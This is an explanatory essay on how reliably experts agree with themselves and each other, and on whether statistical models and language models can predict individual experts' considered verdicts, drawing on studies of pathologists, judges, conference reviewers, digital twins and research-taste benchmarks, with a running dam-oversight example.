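Researchers in medicine and forensics have measured how often experts agree with themselves, which the sentencing studies could not do, by giving experts the same case again months later. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 pathologists examine a set of 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. When a pathologist's first diagnosis was invasive cancer, the second was the same 92% of the time. When the first was atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it, the second was the same 53% of the time. A model that predicted a pathologist would repeat a diagnosis of atypia would therefore be wrong nearly half the time.

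Fingerprint examiners were more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months, giving each 25 pairs of prints they had already compared. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive. They repeated their original decision on 90% of pairs from the same finger and 86% of pairs from different fingers. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive", and no examiner repeated any of the four false matches in the retest.

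Examiners were inconsistent mainly on certain pairs and almost always repeated their decisions on others. A dam operator would prefer roughly this mix of clear cases and cases that could go either way. Examiners were also less consistent on the pairs they had rated as difficult, so an overseer who records how close each decision was could help a predictor learn which cases to send back, with almost no extra work.

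An expert's second verdict can also change because the circumstances have changed. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their decision. A predictor that knew what the examiners had been told might have predicted these changes, so they were not random inconsistency.

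### Two committees and the same papers

Groups of experts can also reach different verdicts on the same work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

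The 2021 agreement rate of 77% gives an accuracy ceiling of 77% to 87% for predicting one committee's decision. Always guessing "reject" would be right 77% of the time, so even the best possible predictor could improve on that by at most 10 percentage points. The agreement rate may also be too high. *The Review Lottery* (2026) points out that authors withdrew 118 of the papers from both committees, so those papers could not count as disagreements. Without them, agreement falls to 73%, always guessing "reject" is right 74% of the time, and the ceiling is at most 84%.

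The committees agreed least about rare verdicts. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentation at the conference and the other chose 25, with only three in common. They flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, again with only three in common. They agreed on whether to flag about 96% of papers because both left almost every paper unflagged, but each flagged only about one in eight of the papers that the other flagged. People checking AI outputs for rare dangers could likewise agree on nearly every output while seldom flagging the same ones as dangerous.

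Unanimous verdicts were not always repeatable either. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. The senior reviewers had some idea of which decisions were close. Counting a disagreement as a match when a senior reviewer had marked the decision as borderline reduced the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

To find the source of the inconsistency, Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 review score into a quality that all reviewers recognised, the reviewer's general generosity and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The shared and personal parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27. If reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging three scores would cancel out much of the personal part, and the average scores from two committees would have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, only slightly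 above the 0.50 expected from single reviewers. Members of a committee may have influenced one another, which would make averaging their scores less effective at cancelling out personal opinions.

The agreement rate can also change over time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites estimates that an accepted paper's chance of being accepted again at ICLR, another machine learning conference, fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. It also describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted 12 published psychology articles, and journals rejected eight of the nine that went to reviewers. The researchers had replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, so this was not a simple repeat of the original reviews.

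Experts can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Among the papers accepted in 2014, review scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be more consistent than human committees. So a developer could raise the accuracy ceiling by replacing people with models, without making the verdicts any better.

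### Precedent and sympathy

Even when a verdict is predictable, the expert's stated reasons may be a poor guide to it. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had been convicted of aiding crimes by another army. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

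Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges an earlier ruling that required this proof and gave others one that did not. They also varied the defendant, who in one version regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war had no bearing on the legal question. The judges had 55 minutes with the briefs, the trial judgment and the precedent.

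The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction about 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never the defendant's character. A predictor built from those reasons, or from the professors' beliefs about judges, would have relied on the wrong information.

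Later experiments support the result on precedent more strongly than the result on sympathy. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, found a barely detectable effect of precedent among 299 judges in seven countries. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law mattered, and no evidence that sympathy did. The original experiment had only about eight judges for each version of the case, so it may have exaggerated the effect of sympathy.

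According to Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), law students given the same war crimes file followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, the reverse of what judges did. Developers who want to predict a senior engineer's verdicts therefore can't assume that verdicts from cheaper junior engineers are an adequate substitute.

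### A language model given the same file

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes file to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. It worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full documents were too long. GPT-4o followed the precedent more closely than the judges did, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The difference was largest when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction, where GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and about 40% of the judges did.

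Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of the decision they recorded, while GPT-4o never did this. If a tenth of verdicts are recorded wrongly, a predictor that knew what every judge meant to decide would still match only about 90% of the recorded verdicts.

Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better judge. They point out that its decisions resembled those of the students, and few people think students would make better judges than experienced professionals. But resembling students on one legal question is weak evidence about judging in general. They also argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result. But if sympathy did sway the judges, none of them mentioned it in their reasons, so it is hard to call this wise flexibility. Whether GPT-4o judged better depends on whether a judge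 should apply the rule or do what seems fair, which the experiment cannot settle.

GPT-4o was clearly poor at predicting judges' decisions. When Posner and Saran asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 (72%) for three versions of the case and 17 (68%) for the fourth. The share of real judges who upheld it ranged from about 40% to 100% across the versions. Some of that range is probably chance, because so few judges decided each version, but GPT-4o predicted almost no difference between them. Telling GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges also didn't make its own decisions depend on sympathy.

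Newer models were not reliably closer to the judges. In 12 of 14 reruns with other models or settings, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most advanced models in the test, differed from the judges much more than GPT-4o did. These reruns asked the models to decide the case, not to predict the judges' decisions, so a newer model might still predict them well. Posner and Saran suspect that models learn from their training text the official account of judging, in which judges just apply rules. A model asked what the dam engineer would conclude might similarly reproduce the engineering manual. It would need examples of the engineer's actual verdicts to predict what the engineer would conclude.

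### Models that beat the experts they copy

A model trained on an expert's verdicts can be more accurate than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies each test score by a fixed weight and adds the results. He chose the weights to reproduce the clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31.

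The models did better because they were consistent. A clinician might give a test score more weight on Monday than on Friday, or be influenced by the previous patient. The model keeps the clinician's usual weights and drops these fluctuations. Let m be the correlation between the model's judgments and the truth, c the correlation between the expert's judgments and the model's, and u the contribution of any valid insight that the model misses. Then

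expert's accuracy = m × c + u

Suppose a model of the dam engineer has an accuracy of 0.6 and the engineer's judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's. If the engineer's departures from the model are pure noise, u is 0 and the engineer's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The engineer does better than the model only if u is greater than 0.12, and what the engineer learns from a phone call to the drilling company could add that much.

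Later research supports Goldberg's result. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) combined data on 249 judgment tasks from 86 articles and found that replacing people with linear models of their own judgments improved accuracy on average. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found an advantage, but it was larger when researchers could check the judgments against an objective outcome than when the standard was subjective. Many oversight questions have no objective outcome to check against.

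The gain in Goldberg's study was small, and little of it came from the clinicians' particular expertise. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later showed that models with random weights did almost as well, at 0.30, as long as each weight had the right sign. A model fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. When developers know the right answers, training on them can work much better than training on an expert's verdicts.

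Removing inconsistency also leaves systematic errors in place. A model trained on the decisions of judges who favour sympathetic defendants would favour them too, and more consistently than the judges do.

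## Predicting one person's slow judgments

Goldberg could build a model of each clinician because each one had assessed 861 patients. At five hours per verdict, the dam engineer would need more than two working years to assess that many reports. In 2018 Evans and colleagues looked for a method that would take less of the judge's time. They collected many fast judgments and fewer slow ones, and tested whether algorithms could use the fast ones to predict the missing slow ones.

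A fast judgment is good enough for a lecture with inaudible sound, which seems useless both at first glance and after careful study. But a fluent lecture full of errors seems useful until somebody checks its sources. An algorithm that learned to tell these cases apart would need slow judgments mainly for cases like the second.

### Two tasks and three deadlines

In the estimation task, people decided whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could not look anything up. In the fact-checking task, they used a search engine to decide whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. One statement was that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact supplied the correct answers.

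Each person stated a probability that the claim was true, then had two chances to revise it. The three answers were due 15, 75 and 255 seconds after the start for estimation questions, and 30, 120 and 480 seconds for political statements. The last answer counted as the slow judgment, even if the person had stopped thinking before the deadline. Slow judgments therefore took at most about eight minutes.

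More than 800 people gave roughly 25,000 judgments, about 70% of them on estimation questions. The median participant in each task answered only five questions.

The algorithms had to predict slow judgments that the researchers had held out from training. The score is the mean of (h − ĥ)², where h is the probability a person ended up with and ĥ is the prediction. Lower scores are better. This works like the Brier score, except that the target is the person's answer rather than the truth. If someone ends up giving a false statement a 70% chance of being true, the perfect prediction is 70%.

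### Knowing the truth without knowing the verdict

The table shows the scores when the algorithms could train on all the slow judgments outside the test set.

| Method | Estimation | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
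| True answer, full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| True answer, typical confidence | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best method had 29% less error than always answering 50% on estimation, but only 10% less on fact-checking. It pooled everyone's answers to a question and modelled how they changed over time, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. Collaborative filtering, which film sites use to predict one person's ratings from other people's, accounts for the individual but scored slightly worse. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that an algorithm can predict how one person's verdict will differ from everybody else's.

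The fifth row describes an imaginary predictor that has every correct answer and predicts that each person will give it with complete confidence. This did much worse than always predicting 50%. If a statement is true and someone gives it a 60% chance, the squared error is 0.16 for a prediction of 100% and only 0.01 for a prediction of 50%. If the person is badly mistaken and answers 10%, the squared errors are 0.81 and 0.16.

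The version in the last row also knows the truth, but predicts the average probability that people gave to true or false claims. The difference between the last two rows shows roughly how unsure people were. On estimation, √(0.216 − 0.111) is about 0.32, so people gave the correct answer a probability of about 68% on average, compared with about 64% on fact-checking. Similarly, a predictor that has correctly worked out that a dam report is sound must still predict whether the engineer will recognise this.

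The score for assuming the true answer is also the participants' squared error, because it measures how far their answers were from the truth. On political statements, their slow judgments scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Evans reports a similar problem in an earlier pilot with paid online workers. Accuracy on political statements rose from 56% for the quickest answers to 65% for the slowest, but squared error tended to rise too, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. People given up to eight or nine minutes and a search engine did not reach anything close to a considered verdict.

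### Problems with the data

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of predicting slow judgments, partly because the fast and slow judgments were too similar. Participants in the pilot seldom used all their time, and on political statements only 5% of answers switched sides during the final six minutes. Repeating the three-minute answer would therefore have predicted the final side about 95% of the time on those statements, but it would have missed every case in which further research changed the person's mind.

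This similarity also makes the project's most encouraging result hard to interpret. When the researchers left only 3% of the slow judgments in the training data, the best algorithms still kept about two-thirds of their advantage over always answering 50%. This would save a lot of human time if it held for harder tasks, but fast judgments can easily replace slow ones when the two are nearly the same.

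The team also couldn't distinguish differences between people from noise. They ranked participants using a random half of the data, measured their performance on the other half, and found that the best two-thirds might all have been equally skilled. Most people answered too few questions to reveal much about their abilities, and everyone was trying to give the same correct answer, which left little room for personal standards. The team tried a third task, asking researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

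Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions. The language models the team tried overfitted the training questions and did not learn what makes a new question difficult. The more successful algorithms relied on other people's answers to the same question, which the dam operator would not have for a new report.

Evans and colleagues recommended using tasks that reward longer research, collecting more answers from each person, and asking for richer responses than a single probability. They also suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments to limit the cost.

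### What better language models change

A current language model could answer many of the 2018 questions correctly, which would bring it close to the predictor given the true answers. If it were also given people's typical confidence, it could score about 0.112 on fact-checking, better than any algorithm in the experiment. On estimation, other people's answers were more useful for prediction than the true answers. A model that used both might do better still, especially if it could identify the questions that mislead people.

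Models have been poor at estimating how hard exam questions are for students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions, including some from the US medical licensing exam, and compared the estimates with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the model put the questions in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Models tended to overestimate the students, perhaps because the questions were easy for the models themselves.

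GPT-5 improved to 0.47 when the researchers averaged its ordinary estimate with others it made while imitating weak, average and strong students. The model therefore contained some of the necessary knowledge, but it was hard to extract. Newer models may do better, but in this study models that were better at solving problems did not reliably make better estimates.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 experiment. Ought has discontinued the web app that collected the judgments, but still offers the data, the code and a program for generating more estimation questions. Testing a current model on the old judgments would take little work, but they have been public for years, so the model has probably seen them in training. A new experiment with longer deliberation would be much more informative.

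### Simulating particular people

Later researchers have mostly tried to predict survey answers, which are much easier to collect than slow judgments. They give a language model a record of one person and ask it to answer as that person would. Many call the result a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults built from two-hour interviews. The participants also answered, twice and two weeks apart, questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original headline result was that the simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70% for simulations that used only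 demographic facts such as age and race.

The 85% is a ratio, not the share of answers the simulations got right. A later version of the paper, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the underlying accuracy figures.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
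| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations was 92% as accurate as the person's own repeat answers. Always giving the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, was 75% as accurate. The simulation therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own repeat answers, which is a substantial gain. A better predictor might even beat the 79.5% rate at which people agree with themselves, since their inconsistency lowers that rate more than it lowers the highest accuracy a predictor could reach.

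The personal information didn't help predict people's choices in five economic games played for real money. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 using interviews and surveys, 0.27 using demographics alone and 0.28 using the average choice as every prediction. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

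### When the average answer does better

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to about 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans, covering personality, reasoning and economic preferences, among other topics. Digital twins, which are models of each person built from these answers, seemed to perform well, with about 88% of the accuracy of people's own repeat answers. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

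The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20. On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, almost the same as the 0.746 for models that received only demographic facts. The twins also gave near-perfect answers to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, which is the same mistake as predicting the true answer in the 2018 experiment.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why the two studies of the same twins seem to disagree. A twin can get close to most people's answers just by predicting the average answer to each question. In the paper's reconstruction of the original test, the twins were 89.0% as accurate as people's repeat answers, while predicting other participants' average answer was 92.6% as accurate. The average also beat the language model in the paper's three other datasets. Correlating predictions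 with answers across people on the same question removes this advantage, because predicting the same answer for everyone cannot show who will answer higher or lower.

To find out what the twins were missing, the researchers divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's reaction to that question + noise

The dam engineer's general tendency might be strictness, and the reaction to a particular question might be a dislike of second-hand soil data. Participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise. General tendencies accounted for 6.4% of the variance around the average answers, reactions to particular questions for 54.8%, and noise for 38.8%. The twins captured only about a tenth of the lasting reactions to particular questions, while a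 person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

Most of what the twins missed was therefore predictable in principle. Personal records helped much more when they were relevant to the question. The twins did far better on people's support for particular policies than on other topics. Relevance may also explain why Park's simulations did well on social attitudes. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten.

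Extra training helped only in some circumstances. Park's team raised a smaller model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other participants' answers to the same survey questions it had to predict. In the 19 new studies, a model trained on the participants' answers to earlier questions became worse at predicting their individual reactions. Predicting an engineer's verdict on a new dam report is more like the second case, because no other engineer has reviewed the report.

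Whether the predictions are good enough also depends on their purpose. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can reproduce a group's average response while revealing little about who differs from it. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged. A pollster may need only the average, but an operator needs to know which reports this engineer would reject.

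A person's past verdicts on similar questions seem to be the most useful information for predicting their next one. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), LLM twins of individual finance chiefs predicted each chief's optimism in business surveys from 2002 to 2025 most accurately when given that person's answers to previous surveys.

### From quick answers to considered ones

None of these twin studies measured considered verdicts. Asking someone the same survey question two weeks later shows whether their answer is stable, but a person can give the same hasty answer twice.

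In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that these polls often find substantial changes in average opinion. A predictor trained on the first survey would learn to predict the opinions people held before they deliberated.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether language models could predict such changes. They gave five models the demographic details of each of the 526 American voters at a 2019 deliberation event, along with the same briefing materials. On questions about the opposing party, the voters' average hostility fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated voters' hostility rose by 0.50 with GPT-5.1, fell by between 1.04 and 1.42 with three other models, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3. A prediction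 of no change would have been more accurate than any of the five models' predictions.

The models may have reacted more to the presence of extra text than to its arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefings with encyclopedia articles about subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 with both models they tested, more than three times the change among real voters. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had only 13 demographic facts about each person and, in the main test, read the briefings without any discussion. Twins with detailed personal records might do better.

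Quick answers are therefore a reasonable substitute for considered verdicts when further thought rarely changes them, but an overseer is most useful when further thought does change the answer. Suppose the dam engineer would keep their ten-minute impression after a full day's review for 950 of 1,000 reports. A model that perfectly predicted the ten-minute impressions would match 95% of the considered verdicts, but it would be wrong about all 50 reports where the review changed the engineer's mind.

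To learn about those 50, developers would need both the quick impression and the considered verdict from the same engineer. Evans also suggests recording how people deliberate, including their notes and web searches, so that a model could learn to predict slow judgments without first seeing a fast one. The engineer's record might show which calculations they redid and when they decided to check where the soil data came from.

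## Predicting how experts assess research

AI developers who hope to automate safety research need to tell good research proposals from bad ones, and experienced researchers don't have time to read thousands of them. A model that could predict the researchers' verdicts could do much of the sorting. Assessing a proposal takes more thought than answering a survey question, and usually nobody can look up the right answer.

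Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that human researchers had pitched to an Anthropic fellowship, and had the model infer questions that might have prompted them. They added some questions, settled on 45, and had the model write three new proposals for each. One proposal describes experiments to test whether an AI that has worked under a monitoring system becomes better at evading it.

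Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (typical for a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and stated their confidence. Four researchers independently rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Agreement was 53% for all initial ratings, barely better than chance, and 68% for ratings that researchers gave with strong confidence after discussion.

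Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, to 49%. Agreement among confident ratings rose from 59% to 68%, while agreement among the rest fell below 50%. Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

A language model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time might resolve many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter. Those differences would probably remain after a longer review, but a predictor could learn them if it had enough information about the researcher.

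For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. Ratings from the other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, which they use as their estimate of human accuracy.

### Scores close to chance

Nineteen language models received the researchers' scoring guide and predicted which proposal in each pair a particular, unnamed researcher had preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, at 41%.

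With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, and every model except Fable 5 was within two standard errors of chance. Fable 5's score is also weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would score about 60% on average. The actual scores averaged 52% and varied about as much as they would from random guessing.

Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence that it has some ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, a gain of about 11 pairs. When it had to score each proposal separately, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

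General progress in AI has not clearly made models better at this task. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored only 51% and 48%. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, released nine months before Opus 5, scored 56%, though differences this small could be due to chance.

### Where the models went wrong

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability that some models gave to a proposal by up to 25 percentage points on average, compared with about four points for Fable 5. Baig and colleagues averaged the predictions over both orders, but the models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), another test of research taste, counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders.

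Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The researchers and the models had the same scoring guide, with instructions to ignore this. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied mainly on this fit 42% of the time. Fable 5 got 69% of pairs right when the proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one.

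Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points on average. Fable 5 rose only to 47%, so hiding the question did not reveal any skill at judging these pairs, though there were only 18 of them. In dam oversight, if the operator asks how far the water can rise, a model with a similar bias might prefer a report that gives a figure to one that correctly explains why the soil data cannot support any figure.

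Baig and colleagues also gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often turned the examples into crude rules about what a particular researcher liked. One explanation described a researcher as a cautious scorer who marks down ideas that depend on synthetic data and rewards security tests on real software.

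The team considers such rules a poor substitute for research taste. The rules are less objectionable if the aim is to predict one person's verdict, because a rule such as "this engineer distrusts second-hand soil data" may be exactly what the predictor needs. But the models' rules did not reliably improve their predictions.

### How considered the verdicts were

The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals individually and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is much longer than a fast judgment takes, but far less than the five hours Ought suggests for a considered verdict. Each proposal describes a project that would take two people about four months. The number of misreadings also suggests that the researchers were short of time.

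The comparison between models and people is also uneven because only the researchers discussed the proposals. Before discussion, even when a researcher confidently scored two proposals on different questions at least two points apart, the scores matched other researchers' preferences only 59% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 79%. Fable 5's 60% may therefore be closer to the performance of a researcher working alone than the headline comparison suggests, although the 59% and 60% come from different sets of pairs.

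Selecting confident ratings and large score gaps made the labels more reliable but excluded close calls, so 77% overstates how often researchers agree about proposals in general. An AI grader sorting real proposals would have to judge close calls too.

The labels also depend heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, and three together supplied 79. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, human accuracy falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to eight, and with so few pairs, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance.

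### The ceiling at 77% agreement

Researchers agreed with each other on TASTE as often as the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, so the formula again puts the accuracy ceiling between 77% and 87%. But guessing scores only 50% on TASTE, so a predictor has much more room to show skill than it did on the committees' decisions, which were mostly rejections. Fable 5 covered between 27% and 37% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

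This range is approximate because the formula assumes that the two verdicts are independent and interchangeable. The labels on TASTE are confident verdicts reached after discussion, whereas the ratings used to check them could have any level of confidence. Suppose the labels were always right and the other researchers picked the better proposal 77% of the time. Agreement would still be 77%, but a perfect predictor could score 100%.

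The two proposals in a pair also often had different raters, so the team combined one researcher's score for the first with another's score for the second. The two researchers may use the scale differently, which would make agreement look lower than it is. When Baig and colleagues compared only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which would put the ceiling between 83% and 91%. But that check covers only 50 of the pairs.

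The study also did not measure how often a researcher would express the same preference again months later. That rate is the relevant limit on the accuracy of a predictor that knows whose verdict it is predicting.

### Sound and unsound proposals

Conference reviews provide many more expert verdicts than ten researchers can. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. A language model extracted the research plan from each paper and removed the results. A proposal counts as sound if its experiments can properly test its hypothesis. The dataset includes only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness, and it leaves out those with middling scores. By the reviewers' scores, 641 proposals were sound and 458 were not.

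Twelve language models then classified the proposals. They approved 91.8% of the sound ones on average, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals rejected | Average of the two |
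|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 80.1% | 58.2% |

Random guessing would average 50% in the last column. The strict instructions changed how readily the models rejected proposals, but hardly changed their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. An operator who told a predictor to be tougher on dam reports might similarly get more rejections without making them more accurate.

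The reviewers had read the full papers, so the results may have influenced their scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers assess 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals whether the labels came from the reviewers or the researchers.

The paper's percentages imply that the two sets of labels agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. The researchers who saw only the plans rejected 74% of them, while 64% were unsound by the reviewers' scores. A model that always answered "unsound" would therefore match 74% of the researchers' verdicts. With ordinary instructions, the models matched only about half.

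GPT-5.4 did notice obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An overseer might use such a model to catch obvious errors and still need an expert for subtler ones. The models tested are several months behind the current ones, which may do better.

### Predicting judgments of novelty

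Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, searched ICLR 2026 reviews for explicit praise or criticism of a paper's originality. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, this gave them 154 ideas from highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer disputed, and 145 from poorly rated papers whose originality no reviewer praised. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, which they assumed were less novel than the first group.

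To check that assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and generated ideas, including 25 on which Opus 4.6 had chosen wrongly. Without knowing which was which, the professor preferred the human idea in every pair.

Six AI graders chose the more novel idea in each pair, and small changes to their instructions had large effects. One prompt told the grader that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included a generated idea, GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts under the two prompts 55.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower without the mention of reviewers.

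Two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be correct, whatever the right labels are. Testing prompts on human-written papers could also mislead a developer choosing between them, because the same change in wording shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about seven points on those papers.

The usual ways of improving accuracy did not help much. Supplying related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points for some graders and made no significant difference for others. Reducing reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most seven points and sometimes raised it. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 even with unlimited web search, and it cost ten times as much to run.

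Opus 4.6 did fairly well when it assessed human-written ideas one at a time, with an average F1 score across the two outcomes of 80.5 out of 100. But Sternlicht and colleagues had selected ideas from opposite extremes, and the ordinary ideas in between would probably be harder to assess.

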